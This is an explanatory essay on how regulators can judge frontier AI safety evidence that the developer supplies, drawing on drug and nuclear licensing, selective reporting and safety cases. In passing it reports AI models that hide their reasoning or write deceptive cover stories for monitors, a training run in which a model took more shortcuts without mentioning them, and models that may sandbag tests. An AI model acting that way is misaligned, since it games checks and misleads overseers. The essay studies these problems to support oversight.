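# How a regulator can judge frontier AI safety when the developer supplies the evidence

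## Who holds the safety evidence when a government reviews an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the leading versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A government judging whether such a model is safe enough to release has to rely heavily on the company that built it. The company ran most of the tests, keeps the training records, and employs many of the people who can interpret either.

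Regulators of medicines and nuclear power have for decades judged safety using evidence supplied by the companies they regulate. In those fields, the company seeking permission is the applicant, the public body that grants or refuses it is the approving authority, and everything the applicant hands over to support its request is the submission. For an AI model, the applicant would be the developer. As of December 2026, however, the United States does not generally require approval before a model is released. It has voluntary testing, some state laws and several bills.

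### What makes a decision an approval

An approval is the consent that the law requires from an authority before a product can be sold or put into operation. The product is prohibited until the authority consents, so gaps in the evidence count against the applicant.

Lighter duties let the developer proceed without approval. It may have to notify the authority that a model exists or that a release is coming, publish its safety plans or test results, or give officials access to try the model or inspect its records. Officials who find something alarming still need a separate power to stop the release. Even with that power, they must find a reason to use it, whereas an approval system requires the developer to justify the release.

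American drug law has tried both automatic and explicit approval. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to file evidence of safety before it sold a new drug, but its application took effect automatically after sixty days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was weak. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. If she had done nothing, the application would have taken effect. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve each new drug and to demand proof that it works as well as that it is safe.

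By that measure, the current federal arrangement for AI falls short of even the 1938 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government 30 days of access to a new model but does not require a licence or clearance.

### What the developer has and the authority lacks

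An authority depends on the developer for tests, for data and for expertise.

Testing a frontier model takes the model itself and enough computing power to run it many thousands of times. The developer has both from the first day of training. It also has versions the public never sees: copies saved partway through training, copies from before the safety training, and copies that do not refuse dangerous requests. If officials ask the public version for help with a biological weapon and it refuses, they learn only that the refusal works on that wording. They could find out in an afternoon whether the model has the knowledge by testing a copy that does not refuse. The developer also knows the results of all its tests, including the ones it did not report.

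The data in question mostly record which texts the developer trained the model on, which tasks the model practised, what behaviour was rewarded, what went wrong and how engineers fixed it. A high score on a safety test means little if the test's questions were in the training text, and only the developer can check that thoroughly. Officials have to ask the developer about training data, model architecture and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because the developer holds that information. The Congressional Research Service warns companies that join the voluntary review to expect more probing questions on these subjects.

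Developers can hand over files more easily than expertise, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, openly allows for this imbalance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting the companies, which hold much of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. Those public bodies and the companies draw their experts from the same small pool. Since contributing to the report, one writer has gone to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

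Reporting in November 2026 made it clearer how much more AI companies can know about their models than the public does. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that staff have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, but they were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how representative they are. The claim about capability has better support, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. Nobody outside the company could have learned from the public models that such a system existed.

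An approval system that begins at public release would never review a model that its developer keeps internal. Mills found insiders debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, an authority needs to know about models even when no one has applied for approval to release them.

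### How drug and nuclear regulators place the burden

In American drug approval, the company must produce the evidence at every stage. Before it gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the human trials. It then designs, pays for and runs those trials, usually in three phases with growing numbers of patients. Finally, it files an application with full reports of the studies, details of manufacture and the proposed label. FDA reviewers read the application, rerun analyses on the patient data and inspect factories and trial sites, but the agency conducts almost none of the trials itself. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examines what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. It calls the stages "approval gates", at each of which the developer must demonstrate safety and efficacy before it can test the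 product on humans or sell it. The agency agrees the test protocol with the company in advance and can inspect the company's data, processes and systems at will.

Nuclear licensing places the same burden on the applicant, but the evidence consists largely of calculations because nobody can test a power station with full-scale meltdowns. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to operate a commercial reactor without a licence, and applicants must file a safety analysis report with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In it the company describes the site and design, proposes operating limits, and analyses postulated accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, to show that radiation doses would stay within the legal limits. The Commission's staff compare the report with a published review plan, send the applicant written questions, repeat some of the calculations with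 their own tools, and write up their findings. If an opponent contests the licence at a hearing, the applicant bears the burden of proof. British regulators call the applicant's argument a safety case, and AI developers have borrowed the term for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Why the applicant carries it, and at what price

The usual defence of this arrangement starts with the fact that the company designed the product and knows it better than any official could. The company also expects the profit, so it seems fair that it should pay for the evidence rather than the taxpayer. The strongest argument is probably about incentives. A company that cannot sell until it has proved its case will look for proof, whereas one that may sell until somebody else proves harm has a reason not to look.

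When the applicant supplies the evidence, the authority sees the product through the applicant's choices about which hazards to study, which tests to run and when to stop. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to a further problem in new fields, where clear benchmarks do not yet exist and knowledge is concentrated in industry. The regulator then needs the industry's help to decide what counts as good evidence, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest and regulatory capture (a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees). The Institute also expects high compliance costs to reduce the number of smaller developers, to the benefit of large ones.

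Another objection to FDA-style approval is delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the idea, gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions. According to the essay, the FDA first approved the drug three years after it became available in Europe, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and broader estimates that FDA delay in general causes tens of thousands of deaths per decade. These estimates depend on guesses about how quickly doctors would have started prescribing the drugs. They also leave out the people whom the same caution protected, as Kelsey's did. The objection still has force, because the victims of a wrongly approved drug can be identified and those of a wrongly delayed one mostly cannot,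 so an authority that responds to blame will tend to be too slow.

The arguments from incentives and cost for placing the burden of proof on the applicant also apply to AI, but the argument from knowledge is weaker. A drug company can usually say what its product is for. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA mostly judges safety and efficacy in narrow contexts, while a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model that others build on) has no single purpose and can show capabilities nobody expected. Some of Mills's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A developer in that position holds nearly all the evidence about its model but may still not understand it. The burden of proof can sensibly stay with the developer, since nobody else is better placed to carry it, but a regulator should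 not assume that the developer has whatever information is missing.

### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed reviewing algorithms before sale in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which predates the current models. He argued that some classes of algorithm had become too complex and opaque for liability after the fact to control. He wanted a specialist federal agency that could sort algorithms by their potential for harm and keep the most dangerous off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective.

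The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale*, published in December 2023 after interviews with 20 experts, compared foundation models with products the FDA regulates. The closest comparison was with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. The report judged foundation models to be at least as complex as these devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It recommended an approval gate before a model reaches the market, with compulsory third-party audits as part of that gate, and a second gate in high-risk areas for products that other companies build on the model. It also acknowledged that defining the gate would take significant work. "Safe and effective" has a workable meaning for a pacemaker, but not yet for a system that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts legislation.

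In May 2026 the idea reached the White House, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-assisted hacking. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would allow the release of risky models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The draft that followed, however, made participation voluntary for developers, and its one mandatory provision directed the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, according to Tech Policy Press. Trump cancelled the signing an hour beforehand, saying the order might slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary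 review of new models* (2026) reports. A month later the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Practice has moved closer to approval than those statements suggest. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes government vetting, observed in July that developers had submitted models for evaluation, withheld them and then released them again, and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. It complained that outsiders did not know what had made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September. If officials can delay a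 release by asking, developers face something like an approval decision, but without the features that make drug approval workable: a known standard, a legal burden of proof and a decision that someone has to justify.

### Who can demand what in December 2026

Congress now has proposals that would put such a system into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create full licensing, requiring approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. This would close the gap left by unreleased models, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private bodies, called independent verification organisations,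 to assess developers, and would set no binding federal safety standards.

For now, the binding American rules come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Six companies have also made a pact with the White House that Duball (2026) describes as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

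The European Union has given the European Commission legal powers over AI models, but developers don't need its approval to release them. Britain relies on agreements with developers. China comes closest to requiring approval before release, but its rules cover generative AI services offered to the public and focus more on the content those services produce than on the dangers of frontier capabilities.

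| Jurisdiction | Who can demand what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal agencies can request 30 days' early access; states can require safety frameworks and incident reports; Congress is weighing powers to block a release | Voluntary (federal); law (states); proposed (Congress) |
| European Union | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model and restrict its sale | Law |
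| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute can test models that developers agree to share | Voluntary |
| China | The internet regulator can require a security assessment and registration before a public generative AI service launches | Law |

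## How evidence from the applicant can mislead, and the signs of it

An applicant that chooses which tests to run and which results to submit can mislead the authority without reporting any false numbers. Deliberate concealment is a matter for the law, but much of the problem arises without bad faith, when people hope for a particular answer and have some freedom in how they look for it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from medicine, where researchers have been able to compare what companies found with what they published.

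### How accurate figures give a false impression

A result can look good largely because of what it is compared with. A new painkiller looks better beside a placebo than beside the best painkiller already on sale. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists typical safety claims about AI models, including an 80% cut in toxic outputs compared with the base model, which is the model before its safety training. The base model is a low bar, and the remaining 20% of toxic outputs may still be too many.

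Evidence can also mislead when it measures the wrong outcome. A drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks. A claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts can mislead in the same way, because the percentage counts every refusal equally. The model could reach 94% while answering the few questions about weapons that matter most.

Test conditions can also make a product look safer than it is. A trial that enrols only younger patients with a single illness will probably find fewer side effects than doctors see later. The equivalent for AI is testing a model with one attempt and no tools when customers will have many attempts and plenty of tools.

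It is easier to overlook when the applicant stopped testing. Suppose a company tests a useless drug at the usual standard of significance, which allows a 5% chance of a false positive. If it checks the results five times as the data come in, and stops as soon as they are significant, the chance rises to about 14%. An AI developer gains by stopping early because a short test can miss a danger. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 98% in 200.

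Finally, the applicant can leave out the results it doesn't like. This is selective reporting, and it is the best documented of these problems.

### Sponsorship and results in medicine

The largest synthesis on industry funding is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It pooled 75 earlier comparisons of industry-funded trials with other trials in various fields, covering more than 8,000 trials, and reached the same or similar results as earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. An earlier version of the Cochrane review drew on 48 studies. It found that sponsored studies more often reported that the product worked, less often found harms, and more often concluded that the treatment was beneficial, according to *How Basic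 Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

Recent trials show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), compared with 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%).

These are correlations, and part of them has an innocent explanation. A company that drops its weak drugs early will have a high success rate in its large trials. The comparisons also rely largely on published trials, so they can't distinguish trials designed to favour the drug from failures that went unpublished. Telling these apart requires a complete list of the trials.

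### The antidepressant files

The FDA has such a list for every drug it approves. A company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and because the agency sees each protocol in advance, the company can't later hide a trial or switch its main outcome. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then looked for each trial in the medical journals.

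The FDA judged about half of the 74 trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome. Journals published nearly all of those. Of the 37 trials that fell short, only four were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgement. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, 23 of the 74 trials had no published results, so at least ten of the unsuccessful trials were published in a form that conflicted with the FDA's judgement.

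Researchers measure an antidepressant's benefit as an effect size, the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so a doctor who read only the journals saw a benefit about a third larger than the full evidence supported.

That doctor would have had little warning. The standard visual check for missing studies is a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its size. If small trials with poor results are missing, the plot should look lopsided. The plots of the published antidepressant trials did not look lopsided for any of the 12 drugs.

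*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison of journal and FDA results for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the other 15 accurately (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs). The gap in effect size had also narrowed, to 0.29 in the journals against 0.24 in the FDA data.

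Of the remaining eight trials, six were unpublished, and five of those tested one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, five of them unsuccessful, but journal readers could find only the two successful ones. The other two of the eight, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a combined article that reported a positive result. The article did not use the planned method to account for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using that method, the drug showed no significant advantage. The article did include the disappointing results of the separate trials, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

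The studies are limited to a single class of drugs and to whether the drugs worked, not whether they did harm. For the newer drugs, the gap in effect size is also fragile, since it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Selective reporting misled doctors who relied on the journals, but not the FDA, which had all the trials. The most useful part of the result for an AI regulator is that the same trials from the same companies produced two different pictures, because only the FDA had a complete list. An authority that sees only the tests a developer chooses to submit is in the doctors' position.

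### Whether good conduct is enough

Defenders of sponsored research reply that companies often run good trials, because they can pay for large samples, trained staff and professional statisticians, and they know that a regulator may inspect their records. Some evidence supports them. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, three times as many as the older ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that the measured benefits were larger in studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With samples this small the difference could be chance, but it suggests that researchers can produce sound data and still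 interpret them generously.

The reply mostly addresses sloppiness, which isn't the main problem. A trial can have careful blinding, complete follow-up and honest arithmetic and still compare the drug with the wrong alternative, or go unpublished. Publishing the protocol doesn't seem to remove the bias towards the sponsor. Among the most cited trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 90% of those with a public protocol and 84% of those without. An authority that checks only whether each submitted test was well run will miss what happened before the test began and after it ended.

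### Weak tests and the wrong version of the model

Poor testing usually hurts a drug company, because the company has to demonstrate an effect and a careless trial tends to blur it. But poor testing can favor a developer who wants to show that a model can't help build a biological weapon, because a careless test can easily miss that ability.

This makes elicitation a central issue for AI. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and small changes in set-up can change a score substantially. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers gave the model a set of computer tasks with and without plausible but wrong advice in the prompt. Its pass rate was 67.4% without the advice and 36.0% with it. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered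 only part of the loss. If the tasks had been dangerous, a developer could have reported either figure truthfully.

Developers sometimes admit that their tests may not show everything a model can do. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) rests part of its case on the claim that the model had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but adds, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." A model that recognises a test and holds back would also score low. This caveat should substantially lower a reviewer's confidence in the claim, yet many developers could omit it from a submission without saying anything untrue.

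A result can also be accurate but describe a different model from the one released. If a developer tests a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) in March, trains the model until May and releases it in June, the March results describe a version that no customer will use. Later changes to the tools, safety filters or time allowed for reasoning can have the same effect.

A public example of this came in April 2025, when Meta's Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Users who tried Maverick for themselves found it worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, tuned for conversation.

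### When a safety measure improves and the behaviour gets worse

Google gave an unusually clear example in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task, such as altering a test so that broken code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

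Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that did not feed into any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

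If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

An official who received only the 61% figure would reasonably conclude that training had made the model better behaved. The figure is correct, but it measures how often the model wrote about shortcuts, and the penalty had taught it to write about them less. Google could see this because it also examined the solutions. In a similar run after Google hid the model's thoughts, talk of hacking stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning was the cause. Google disclosed all of this voluntarily, as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but a less forthcoming developer could have reported only the 61% figure.

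### Reporting the best of many private runs

The best-known AI case of selective reporting also comes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing which one to publish. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the site's leaderboard for models that handle images.

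Every score depends partly on luck, because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different number. If a company enters several versions and keeps the highest score, it selects for luck as well as quality. Even when the versions are equally good, the highest score will, on average, be higher than the score of a single version chosen in advance.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

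LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. It objected that the researchers' simulated gain of 100 points depended on a spread of scores they had chosen. It estimated that a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, and said that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. It said that any company could test privately, under a policy public since March 2024. LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

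Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on the same board, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds only a modest gain. But a company that keeps the best of many scores is exploiting noise, so calling the difference noise doesn't answer the complaint. The site's first response stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a company could still choose that model after seeing all the scores, while the rest stayed hidden.

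A safety review also lacks the correction that LMArena relies on, where new votes on the public leaderboard gradually reduce a score that was inflated by luck. A regulator receives a fixed set of results, so a lucky result goes uncorrected unless somebody repeats the test.

### A worked example: the best of eight

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing one honest safety test. The developer tries eight test set-ups, varying the prompts or the scoring, and submits only the best result. If each set-up independently has a 20% chance of producing a pass, the chance that all eight fail is 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one pass is about 83%.

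| Independent set-ups tried | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 16 | 97% |

A pass should reassure the authority less when it is the best of several results. Suppose that a safe model passes each test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, and that the authority starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the model passes the only test run, the probability that it is safe rises to 82%. If the pass is the best of eight results, the probability should rise only to 55%, because even an unsafe model would probably pass at least one of eight tests. An authority that doesn't know about the other seven will still put the probability at 82%.

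The tests were fine, but the submitted results provided almost no evidence because the developer had selected them. All eight results together would have been strong evidence, since the unsafe model would have passed five or more of the tests only about 1% of the time, and the safe model more than 99% of the time.

Real set-ups are rarely independent, since they test the same model and often share questions. If all eight always gave the same answer, the chance of a pass would stay at 20% despite the extra attempts. In between, the chance depends on how the results are linked. As a simple model, suppose that all eight share one outcome half the time and are independent the other half, which makes the correlation between any two of them 0.5. The chance of at least one pass is then about 52%. Correlation can also help the developer. If the developer picks set-ups that tend to fail on different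 occasions, the chance can exceed 83%, and five set-ups would guarantee a pass if no two ever passed together.

All of this can happen even when the developer is honest. Engineers try different set-ups because some of them are broken, and discarding a broken test is good practice. But they inspect a test for faults much more closely when its result is unwelcome. Settling the test's design in advance removes most of the freedom to change or discard it after seeing the result.

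### Signs a reviewer can look for

Vishwarupe and colleagues found that published safety claims often lack the prompts, the instructions for human scorers, or the reasons for choosing a threshold. Developers can have good reasons to keep such details from the public, especially for tests about weapons, but those reasons rarely justify keeping them from the authority. The signs below are reasons to ask questions, not proof that anything is wrong. Their absence also proves little, as the normal-looking funnel plots for antidepressants showed.

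- The submission gives a result without the number of runs, set-ups and model versions that the developer tried.
- The tested version has no identifier, or training continued after the test.
- The main measure, the scoring method or the treatment of failed runs differs from the original plan, or the plan has a later date than the first results.
- A safety claim relies on what the model writes about its behaviour, with no separate count of what it did.
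- The developer reports a percentage change but leaves out the starting rate and the total number of cases.
- Several weak results appear only as one combined figure, or the separate results sit deep in an appendix.
- The testers had fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time than a determined user would have.
- The developer compares the model with its own untrained version or an old rival, and never with the level of risk that the authority cares about.
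- Testing stopped soon after a favourable result, and nobody wrote down beforehand when it would stop.
- A score falls just below a danger threshold, and the developer doesn't explain how it chose the threshold.
- Research papers, incident reports or former staff mention tests that the submission leaves out.
- Every test in the submission went well.

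## Deciding before the tests what evidence will be enough

A regulator can take away much of a developer's freedom to select evidence by fixing the questions, methods and pass mark before anyone has seen a result. Statisticians call this pre-specification. If a developer has named in advance the one test set-up that counts, it can't run eight and submit only the best result.

### Registration and agreed protocols

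Drug companies make part of this commitment in public. An American rule, cited in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026), has covered most drug trials since September 2007. The company must enter the treatment, the main outcome, the planned number of patients and the design on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. If it registers heart attacks as the main outcome and later reports cholesterol instead, anyone can see the switch.

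A company can also get the FDA's agreement to a trial's design before the trial starts. Under a procedure Congress wrote into law in 1997, the company sends the protocol with specific questions, such as whether the number of patients is large enough, and the agency aims to reply within 45 days. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change a written agreement only if the company consents or if officials identify a new scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. The agreement doesn't guarantee approval, but it makes it hard for the company to change the trial's question, or for the agency to demand a different trial, once the results are in.

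A similar plan for an AI model would have to settle:

- the exact version, with its tools, safety filters and reasoning time
- the claim under test, and the result that would refute it
- the tasks, the elicitation effort and the number of attempts
- how to score answers and treat failed runs
- the pass mark, and when testing stops

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers list each safety claim in a paper with its scope, its uncertainties and the materials needed to check it. If the researchers couldn't show those materials even in confidence, they couldn't use the claim to argue that a model was below a danger threshold. A regulator could adopt the same rule.

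Registration works for drugs partly because a drug trial is hard to hide. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the FDA, hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trial. An AI developer can run a test overnight on its own computers, learn that the model passes, and register the test the next morning. A registered plan therefore means little for AI unless the developer also has to log every run, or the authority holds back some of the questions until the plan is final.

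### What the law counts as enough

A plan can specify the tests without specifying how much proof the regulator requires. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The 1962 amendments define this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA has traditionally interpreted the plural "investigations" to mean two successful trials. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calculates that, at the usual significance level, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, and so a 0.0625% chance (1 in 1,600) of appearing to work in both of two trials.

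Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with supporting evidence, but the strength of the evidence it accepts has varied. Bates and colleagues cite research on drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2016 on the basis of a single main trial. Outside cancer and rare diseases, every one had a result that an ineffective drug would produce less than 0.5% of the time. Yet the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed.

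The substantial evidence standard concerns benefit, whereas a frontier AI review would mostly concern harm, which a careless test can easily miss. The regulator therefore has to ask the applicant to rule out harm above a stated size. Under 2008 FDA guidance, a company seeking approval for a new diabetes drug had to show that the drug was unlikely to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes by more than 80%. This meant that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. Uncertainty counted against the company, because a trial with too few patients gave a wide interval that failed this test.

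For reactors, the standard is "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. The phrase includes no number, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made it workable through detailed rules. One rule from the 1970s capped the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing after a loss of coolant at 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), so applicants knew years ahead what their calculations had to show. Congress could easily copy the phrase into an AI law, but AI regulators don't have the decades of experiments and operating experience on which the reactor limits are based.

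### China's fixed list of tests

A regulator can set the tests itself or let the developer argue that its system is safe. China's registration system for public AI services mostly relies on a fixed list. The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and names 31 risks, including inciting subversion, age discrimination and copyright infringement. Providers must build three banks of test questions and update them at least monthly. According to the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, each pass mark for refusals applies to a sample of 300 questions.

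| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The provider tests its own service, or hires an evaluator, and sends the results to the internet regulator with its registration. The standard also describes how assessors can check the provider's work, for example by sampling at least 10% of its records on data sources and inspecting at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which 96% must be clean. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff in the regulator's local offices also put batches of questions to companies' models themselves and reviewed their training data. Little is public about which questions they use or what score a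 model needs to pass.

Two features of the standard are worth copying. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a developer can't use a filter to reach it. The standard also includes questions that the model should answer, which show whether a developer passed the other tests by making its model refuse nearly everything.

The weakness is that the provider writes the questions. The standard's coverage rules account for only 1,130 of the 2,000, so the provider can fill the rest with easy ones. The pass mark also treats all risks alike. A model tested on every question in a minimum-sized bank could fail all 50 questions on each of four risks, perhaps including promoting terrorism, and still score 90%. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, so some companies helped to set the marks they have to pass.

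Any fixed list also goes out of date, and developers learn to train for it. China's list of 31 risks doesn't include the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help build a biological weapon. A model could pass every test on a list and still be dangerous in ways that nobody thought to test for.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence. It starts with one overall claim about a particular use, breaks that into narrower claims, and sets out the evidence and assumptions under each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the three usual arguments in safety cases for AI. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

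Suppose a developer claims that its model, offered only through its own servers, will not enable an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't complete the attack | 200 attempts on each of 40 test networks, with the best available tools | A single success, or a sign that better prompting raises the score |
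| If it could, filters would block the request | Four weeks of attempts by paid testers to get past them | A method that works repeatedly |
| Staff would cut off anyone who got through | Drills with planted accounts | An account that goes unnoticed for longer than an attack takes |
| Nobody can run the model elsewhere | A security audit | A stolen copy |

Setting the argument out this way shows the reviewer which claims need the closest scrutiny, which a list of test scores would not. If the model can't complete the attack, the developer hardly needs the other three claims. If it can, the whole argument depends on nobody stealing a copy, because a thief would not face the filters or the staff.

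A safety case can fail when the people preparing it set out to confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

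The developer may also choose a conclusion that is easy to reach. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and several judged risk relative to what competitors were doing.

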